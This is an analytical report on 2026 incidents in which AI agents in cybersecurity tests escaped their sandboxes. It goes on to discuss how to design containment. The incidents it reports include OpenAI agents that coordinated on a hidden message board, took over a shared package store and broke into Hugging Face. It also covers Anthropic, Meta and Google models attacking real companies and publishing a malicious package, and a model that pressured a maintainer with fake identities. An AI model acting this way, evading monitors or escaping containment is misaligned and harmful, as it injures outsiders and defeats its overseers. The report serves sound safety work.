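When OpenAI first disclosed its incident, on 21 July, it called the test setting "a highly isolated environment". Each agent had its own sandbox, and the agents in these tests had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one internal package store, called Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for them. Many agents also used the same password for it.

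The first signs of trouble came in May, while OpenAI was training models. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get them through the package store and failed, but the attempt left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. The shared password already let them write to the store, so they did not have to break into anything.

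By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI now acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, gained administrator rights over the package store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and saw that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, so it continued.

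The next warning came only because the agents overloaded the store, which stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of the store, and they took it offline. Over the next day they built a replacement, removed the shared password from new runs and blocked the weak points they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

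Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. Many of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board and internet route were available. Staff had repaired the store, but they had not changed what the model had learned to do with it. The agents soon found another way to leave notes for one another. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through the store.

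On 10 July an agent found 14 working login credentials for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on 41 of its production machines. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

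### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, later told a conference that the company's staff had not known about this second breakout until Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

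OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. It was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's research systems in a separate series of actions that had not contributed to the intrusion. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

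The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a machine outside their sandbox. No other 2026 incident is known to have come closer to a developer's sensitive systems. OpenAI does not report an attempt to take weights, but it locked down the weights of that family of research models within days. It later isolated the copies in restricted storage and began changing their encryption keys.

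### Over a thousand agents on one message board

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate all the agents from one another.

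These agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. But once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined in. The board also let agents do things that none could have done alone, because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. A risk assessment that considers only one agent in one sandbox would miss this group behavior.

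The figures are somewhat uncertain because the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material in around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' work and expect there are others. However, they traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that their data covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

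The two published accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

### What failed at OpenAI

OpenAI's block on direct internet connections worked when an agent tested it, but the package store left a gap. Anyone who could control the store could use its connections, so in practice the sandboxes were only as isolated as the store. The store also connected the agents with one another, although OpenAI had thought of it only as a source of software.

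The shared password made this worse, because any agent that had it could write messages for all the others. Removing it in early July was sensible, but within two days agents had found ways to use the store without it. OpenAI fixed the particular weakness it had found and left the service in place. That kind of repair worked against the Morris worm, but an agent can get around it.

Staff also failed to escalate the warnings, which was at least as serious. The warnings in May, on 27 June and on 5 July each gave them enough information to ask whether the tests should continue. On 27 June the on-call staff did consider this, but wrongly decided that they should. After 5 July OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a faulty service, repaired it and restarted the tests. The company says this sort of agent behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety and security incidents, which may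 explain why nobody connected the warnings.

Most of this account of the warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing the quality of its safeguards and response. No independent party has therefore published an assessment of the decision to let the June test continue, and that decision was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the break-in.

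### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

The connection was already open in Anthropic's tests, so its models did not need to defeat a barrier. Anthropic began checking its cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure and stopped all of them that same day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in the records of 141,006 runs.

All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither company knew that the machines were online.

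In the incident with the most serious effects, the made-up company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, in four runs. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

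Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's own automatic checks removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real and unrelated to the test.

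Anthropic missed a fourth incident in its July search because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts. The company found the incident in August while collecting records for METR. It happened in January, making it the earliest of the four, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, the model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

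Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a developer running tests on this scale should expect rare failures. The rate is also weak evidence of how a model behaves once it is online and stuck on a task, because in most runs the model may never have had a reason to look outside the exercise.

Anthropic identified several controls that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs live, and reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work, since the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either.

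### The same outside evaluator at four companies

OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during a capture-the-flag test. OpenAI gives the same two causes as in Anthropic's first case: the test environment was online by mistake, and the fictional target's name matched a real internet address. The model also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's own data.

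Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Meta, too, attributed the breach to a setup mistake by Irregular that gave the model unintended internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) adds that the model altered the breached company's internal systems, but that page is an AI-generated summary, so the detail needs confirmation from Meta.

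Google's cases happened in May but became public only in September. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such incidents, quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the cases since July but did not think it needed to disclose them publicly because they caused no harm.

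The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the Anthropic cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not as four independent failures of models. Irregular's role at four companies supports this view. A single mistake by a supplier can expose all its customers, and no customer can tell from its own records that the others have the same problem. But the developers had supplied powerful models with reduced safeguards. Each could have tested whether the environment was really offline, and should have done so even with an outside evaluator.

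A spokesperson for Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company had resolved the issues and was developing standards for testing AI models safely. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected setup mistakes as an excuse and called for federal testing standards and containment requirements.

### UK AISI's deliberate internet access

UK AISI's incident differs from all of these because the institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. This made the tests more realistic and let the agents download tools, and it had been normal in the institute's cybersecurity tests. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and this separation held.

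Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. It found 19 actions that went beyond what it had authorised, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

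UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. These people were not part of the test and had not agreed to be its last safeguard.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. This was by far the best response in any of the incidents, but the activity had started up to three days earlier, and the institute had no monitor designed to follow the test while it ran.

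According to OpenAI, the task's instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not say how agents could use the open internet. Schneier (2026), a security expert, read the full instructions and concluded in the commentary *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes and had not broken any rules. UK AISI had assumed that models trained to behave well would leave strangers alone without being told to.

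The institute admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A more explicit rule might have helped, but only if the agent followed it. Nothing in the network stopped an agent from contacting people outside the test. By October, the institute's cybersecurity tests no longer had open internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

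### The cases compared

| Case | Did the testers intend internet access? | Which control failed | Who noticed, and when | What harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No, except for software packages through a shared store | The shared store, its shared password and the response to earlier warnings | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Agents took credentials, internal data and private code |
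| Anthropic, tests with Irregular, January to July | No | Nobody checked that the environment was offline, and nobody watched the runs live | Anthropic found three incidents on 24 July and a fourth in August | Agents took credentials and data and deleted records; malicious code ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI, test with Irregular | No | The environment was online by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | An agent exploited a real website |
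| Meta, test with Irregular | No | The environment was online by mistake | Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August | An agent broke into one company |
| Google, test with Irregular, May | Probably not | Probably the same mistake | Google knew by July and confirmed the cases in September | Agents entered three companies' systems; Google says they did no harm |
| UK AISI, 25–28 July | Yes | The network had no limits on whom agents could contact, and monitoring was not designed for the test | UK AISI's security team, on 28 July | Agents targeted real people; UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm |

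The right repair depends on whether the failure came from a setup mistake or from an unknown software flaw like OpenAI's, a distinction Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also draws. A simple connection test before each run would have exposed Irregular's mistake. OpenAI's sandboxes might well have passed the same test, because they had no direct connection and nobody knew about the flaw in the store.

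However, Anthropic's models reached real customer data using basic methods, such as trying weak passwords, so serious harm did not require a sophisticated escape. It made little difference to the affected organisation whether the agent had broken through a barrier or found none.

Detection was late in almost every case. Anthropic discovered its first incident about seven months after it happened. Several developers searched for incidents only after another developer had disclosed one. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which involved Irregular, and Irregular then reported a similar case to OpenAI. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on who has searched their records and how well. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Anthropic's first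 search missed a case.

Outsiders have since found more activity by OpenAI's agents, mostly from training rather than safety tests. Willison lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and weeks of messages between agents on little-used public wikis. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, confirmed that agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. The weaknesses described here are evidently not limited to cybersecurity tests, so a standard that covered only those tests would miss many runs with similar access.

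### Operational failure or misaligned models?

In July Anthropic judged that its three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around the model, and an alignment failure means that the model does not reliably act as its developers intend. Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise, because they had been told to capture a flag in a simulation without internet access.

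In September, Anthropic revised its view after examining the same three incidents more closely, concluding that the models had also behaved in a misaligned way. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. The company also said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

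The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from different points in the PyPI incident and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the test. So the results contained the information, but the model's progress through the task seems to have affected how it interpreted them.

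The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped its attack on its own, which Anthropic presented in July as a hopeful sign. When the researchers reran that situation, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

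Newer models behave better, but not well enough to replace containment. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using these percentages to predict behaviour on the real internet.

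UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

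Mistaken belief explains the attack on Hugging Face even less well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents cheat. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

Both explanations can be true of the same incident. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. The models could also have prevented them by checking whether they had permission and stopping when they had doubts. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise treats misalignment as a contributing cause, but says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

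The operational failures are the better place to start, because evaluators can check whether a network is closed before a test begins but have no comparable check for a model's behaviour. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. The September findings do change one assumption about containment, because telling a model that it is in a simulation or has no internet access can give it a justification for ignoring signs that its actions are affecting real people.

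## What isolation should surround such a test?

Evaluators cannot rely on an agent to obey instructions to stay inside a test, so the boundary has to hold even when the agent tries to cross it. Any single barrier may have an undiscovered flaw, so containment should not depend on one barrier. In August 2026, OpenAI set itself the goal that taking over one workload (one job on the company's computers) or one supporting service should not by itself give an agent a way onto the internet or into other internal networks.

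To check a test against this principle, evaluators have to assume that each barrier in turn has failed and work out what the agent could reach next. That depends first on where the model itself is running.

### Where the model runs

In most tests, the model stays on the developer's servers and sends commands to the sandbox through an interface. An agent that took full control of the sandbox would still have to break into those servers to copy itself, and the developer could stop it by cutting off its access to the model.

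If the test runs on a machine that holds the model's weights, a single escape from the sandbox may be enough to expose them, because any program that gains full control of the machine can read them. Any outbound access is then a possible route for the weights as well as for the agent's commands. Shutting down the developer's servers would not stop a copy already running elsewhere.

Tests inside a company fall between the two. The sandboxes and the weights may be on different machines in the same research network, so an agent that escapes its sandbox is closer to the weights than it would be if an outside evaluator were testing it over the internet.

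A test can also change from one kind to the other partway through. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, they had it install an open model on the target machine. Cutting off Opus after that would not have stopped the open model. Evaluators who plan to test a full replication attempt should therefore contain the target machines from the start as if they already held a dangerous model.

### The barriers, from the inside out

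Most of the layers below block the agent. Shared services are different, because evaluators add them to let something through.

| Layer | What it protects | What happens if it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Container, a compartment that shares its machine's operating system | Other programs on the same machine | The agent reaches the virtual machine around the container, or the host if there isn't one |
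| Virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system | The host and the other sandboxes on it | The agent reaches the host, but network rules enforced elsewhere still apply |
| Host, the physical computer | Neighbouring tests and anything stored on the machine | The agent can interfere with those tests and switch off any rule that the host enforces |
| Network rules at the sandbox | Systems that the test has no reason to contact | The agent may reach other internal systems, but the cluster's rules still block the way out |
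| Network rules at the cluster, the group of computers running the tests | The internet and the company's other networks | The sandbox's own rules still block the agent, as long as it has not escaped |
| Shared services, such as a package store | The outside world, by making a direct connection unnecessary | The agent can use the service's connections and may reach other agents through it |
| Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys | Systems that ask users to prove who they are | The agent can log in as a legitimate user wherever the network lets it connect |
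| Storage for the weights | The model itself | The agent can read the weights but still has to get them past the network rules |

A container is a fairly weak barrier. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to memory, disks and the network, so a flaw in the kernel can let an agent out of any of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that defeats it is still inside a simulated computer. To get out, the agent needs another flaw, in the software that runs the simulation. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, omits most of the simulated devices of an ordinary one, so there is less code to attack.

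The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* reports that an OpenAI engineer, Abhishek Bhardwaj, argued for microVMs over containers at a conference on 1 July. He warned that models trying to help might attempt to take over their machines "in an overzealous fashion". OpenAI required microVMs for this kind of research workload from 20 July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Virtual machines have flaws too. In August the security company Trail of Bits published a test in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough" for an agent with modern cyber skills. Even a seemingly harmless feature, such as display support, gives the agent more to attack. *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (InfoQ,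 2026) reports that the microVM software Firecracker contained the agents better but still had weaknesses.

InfoQ also stresses that staff need to patch the host quickly. OpenAI's experience in July supports this. Green (2026) points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt its package store, it left unpatched a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a known kernel flaw to escape a container, take over the host and move on to connected systems. A rule against starting tests on machines with overdue patches would have prevented this without any new research.

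Network rules need to be enforced in two places because an agent that takes over a machine can switch off the rules there. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. The agent later got out through the package store.

OpenAI's August plan puts one set of network rules at the sandbox and an independent set at the cluster. It also adds controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary. The company aims to leave agents with "minimal, if any, paths outward" even if they take over an entire cluster.

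### Why "no direct internet access" is not enough

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in July, but agents got online by making the package store send requests for them. OpenAI calls this transitive access.

Evaluators can look for indirect routes to the internet by drawing a map of the systems involved, with an arrow from each system to every other system it can contact. Containment requires that no chain of arrows, however long, leads from the sandbox to the internet. "No direct internet access" is a weaker condition, because it rules out only a single arrow between the two. Each new service can add many chains, because it brings its own connections.

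The map also has to include services that people rarely think about, such as DNS servers, which turn website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model got online through a badly configured DNS server on 20 September, during a training run. A month earlier, the company had announced that one compromised service should not open a way out. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements the company had made since July were not enough.

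A service called a cache is not necessarily safe. A true offline cache holds pages that staff collected beforehand and has no outside connection for an agent to use. OpenAI's research environment had a service called WebCache that could fetch live pages under central controls. In May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face's site, although it was meant for reading the web. Under the August plan, high-risk workloads could use only a cached service for specific needs, while other research could still get case-by-case permission to fetch live pages.

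Shared services also connect the sandboxes, so damage from one run can affect others, including later runs of a different model. In July OpenAI's agents tampered with a trusted test component in the package store, and another test could have loaded their version. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. Agents running on a different model later found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator control.

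The safest fix is to remove the service. OpenAI first blocked the package store, then removed it from the affected research environment. If a test needs software, evaluators can copy in a fixed set of packages before it starts. If they can't avoid running a service, they could give each sandbox its own copy, with no outbound access, and delete it after the run. This takes more storage and setup time, but a model that compromises its copy can't use it to reach other systems.

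### Keys and weights

Network rules do little to stop an agent from using a stolen key on a system it is allowed to contact. The key to the model's own interface needs particular care, because anyone who has it may be able to run the model from another machine without copying any weights.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The test environment may connect only to the model's interface, and evaluators must keep the keys outside the environment. UK AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit suits this arrangement, because a sandbox that only receives commands needs neither the key nor a connection to the model.

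The storage that holds the weights needs its own protection in case every other layer fails. Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic unless somebody has allowed it, and its internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. It has also retired some shared internal services. The effort began in early April and temporarily included about 150 product engineers. Anthropic did most of the work before it learned of the July incidents.

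These measures matter most if an agent gets out of a sandbox inside the company. If the internal network had open traffic and many privileged accounts, the agent would have several possible routes to the weights. If every service requires authentication and outbound traffic is blocked, the agent has to get past more barriers, and somebody could notice each attempt.

### What an air gap would cost

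An air-gapped computer or network has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, so people have to carry data in and out. This seems ideal for a test of self-copying, because the model can't reach the internet through any chain of connected services.

The main difficulty with an air gap is that an agent inside it cannot call a model hosted on outside servers, so the evaluators would have to bring the weights in. The outer barrier would be stronger, but the agent and its weights would both be behind it. If that barrier failed, for instance because somebody carried out an infected drive, as probably happened with Stuxnet, the weights could get out too.

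Hardware adds to the cost of an air gap. The 119-gigabyte file from the experiments by Air and colleagues would fit across two AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two terabytes, a low figure for the size of Anthropic's weights, would need 25 such chips for storage alone. Running the model would take more, and testing many agents at once would take more still. Developers normally share large clusters between many projects, so an air gap would mean reserving part of a cluster or building another.

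Staff would also have to be on site to supervise and stop the test, and would have to carry in every software update by hand. Slower updates would leave known flaws unpatched for longer, so the isolation that strengthens the outer barrier would weaken the inner ones.

In an older post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called the term "airgap" underspecified for AI services that depend on being connected, and said it preferred flexible isolation that lets systems work offline. Constantin reports that the company still thinks complete isolation is out of reach for now, because staff need some outside links to run and watch the tests.

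This argument is persuasive for tests of the largest closed models, but less so for a test of a full replication attempt using open weights. Those weights fit on a few machines and are not secret, and the test needs to contain a working copy that could spread. An air gap is therefore easiest to set up for the test in which an escaped copy would do the most damage.

### A sandbox inside a second sandbox

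UK AISI built a benchmark to test whether agents can escape from containers, and put each container inside a hardened virtual machine. An agent that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, which contains no real infrastructure. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes the benchmark's 18 tasks, which cover three layers of the software that runs containers. The institute published only tasks based on known kinds of weakness and kept a private set for its own use.

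The models frequently escaped when the container had a common setup mistake. The largest models also had some success on tasks of medium difficulty, but none solved the hardest, which UK AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one or two hours. Every successful escape used a publicly known weakness. Agents have since broken out through unknown flaws in the July incident, so these results no longer mark the limit of what models can do. But the finding about setup mistakes has held up. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations that used its sandbox tools and found several setup mistakes that models had used, but no case of a model breaking through the boundary to outside systems.

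While UK AISI was developing the benchmark, one model found an escape route that the designers had not intended. The outer virtual machine is there to contain such unexpected escapes. It helps most if it uses different software from the inner layer, because two barriers built from the same software can share a flaw.

Success also rose steadily as UK AISI let the models work for longer, up to a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A sandbox that holds an agent for an hour may therefore not hold it for a day. Some transcripts from OpenAI's July incident ran to millions of words, so a brief check beforehand would give little evidence about whether a sandbox would hold during runs of that length.

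Anthropic now asks its partners to check their sandboxes in two stages. First, the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses. Then the evaluators tell it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They do this under close human supervision, without internet access, and "ideally inside a second sandbox". Anthropic also wants them to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, which is a much simpler check.

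The second sandbox should be a requirement rather than an ideal, because the trial escape is itself a dangerous test. If the model gets out during the trial, the inner sandbox has failed and only the second one can prevent an accident.

Trials are also better at exposing a bad sandbox than at showing that a sandbox is secure. Suppose an agent would escape in 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. Evaluators who ran 300 trials would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no escape. If they then ran the real test 10,000 times, they could expect about 100 escapes. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and recommends extensive trials because evaluations may involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

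Sandboxes can also change after evaluators have checked them. OpenAI warns in its technical report that gaps can come from human error or from several unrelated changes that matter only in combination. For example, someone may connect a new service for one project without knowing that it gives another project's sandbox a way out. Such changes are the best reason to repeat the check before each run.

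### OpenAI's offline environment

After the September failure, OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live web access during training and now has them search and browse a stored copy of the web. The company said on 23 October that this rule would stay until it had better safeguards, citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Constantin describes a ban that applies to training, but OpenAI's account of the new containment also covers evaluations. Anthropic had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.

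OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models, including a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised in cybersecurity, try to breach the new boundaries. The agents tried to get online, cross internal security lines and pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had separated. They used hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than most outside evaluators could afford.

Some agents combined several weaknesses to escape from microVMs, and others signaled between separate machines through shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of several widely used open-source isolation programs and of the Linux kernel, so other laboratories benefit too. It also added monitoring for the hidden signals.

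According to Constantin, OpenAI said that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is a narrower claim than saying they had found no way out. It means that for some routes the last barrier is a monitor, which has to detect the escape early enough for it to be stopped. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

Still, the exercise is the most demanding test of such a boundary that any developer has made public. It also shows that a better sandbox is not enough on its own. Agents escaped the microVMs that Bhardwaj had recommended in July, and OpenAI had to rely on the layers outside them.

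### What the companies require, plan and leave out

OpenAI now comes closest to the principle that no single failure should let a model escape. Its plan runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, sets separate network rules at two levels, and restricts shared services. OpenAI said in August that the work had caused great cost and delays, and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to the new environment. Tests of Astra and all cybersecurity work must meet the strictest standard. A replication test of a weaker model might not have to, unless someone classed it as cybersecurity work or as high-risk.

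When OpenAI published the August plan, staff were still isolating or replacing the remaining shared services, and continuous testing by AI agents was still in development. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's strongest models were continually testing its containment.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Its new practices add other layers but don't specify where evaluators should enforce the ban on internet access. If the ban exists only in the sandbox's settings, an agent that escapes the sandbox may no longer be subject to it. A second set of rules on separate equipment, as in OpenAI's plan, would still restrict the agent.

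Anthropic asks partners to commit to these practices for cybersecurity evaluations, so they might not cover a test of whether an agent can rent computing power or keep a service running. The practices also allow exceptions for evaluations that need the internet, but Anthropic and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task.

UK AISI's nested sandbox meets the principle for escapes from a container. The institute's July cybersecurity tests did not, because they used a sound virtual machine but did not restrict whom the agents could contact. The institute did not apply the sandbox's design to these tests, probably because they were not explicitly about escaping.

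The largest omission is guidance for tests on machines that hold the model's weights. Anthropic's practices allow a connection only to the model's interface, which implies that the model is on another machine. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company moved the weights of the research models involved in the July incident into restricted storage, but it sets no rule for keeping an agent away from its own weights during a test. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes protections for weights in research clusters, but it predates the 2026 incidents.

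Developers have a good reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed description of the defences around the weights would help a thief, and perhaps an agent, get past them. But without revealing how to get through, developers could disclose whether they ever run such tests with real weights, how many independent barriers would have to fail before the weights could leave, and when somebody last tried to break each barrier.

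## How should the task be designed, and what does a sealed test fail to show?

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, but how hard the agent looks for a way out depends partly on the task's design. OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reviewed many past attempts and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

Those 198 tasks are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

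### Did impossible tasks cause the break-in?

ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent must turn the flaw into a working attack. For some of the flaws, no working attack exists. Wijk and colleagues call these tasks impossible and explain that the test's developers included them by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether an attacker could use a flaw. The first agents to look for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. If an agent rarely gives up and cannot succeed honestly, it has only unintended methods left to try.

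The figures do not prove that the impossible tasks caused the behaviour. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't finish, which gives them more time to come across a message board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board, so time may matter as well as difficulty. The main model in the attack had also learned during training to use improvised message boards.

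Most agents with unsolved tasks probably never used the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and they were spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. About 1,200 agents used the board, so at least 3,200 of the agents with unsolved tasks did not.

The agents' beliefs about scoring also affected their behavior. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task within hours. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also read their records to check how they had got the answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check, so much of the agents' later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was aimed at a check that did not exist. If they had known this, they might have submitted those answers and stopped, which would have ruined the test results but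 left Hugging Face alone.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

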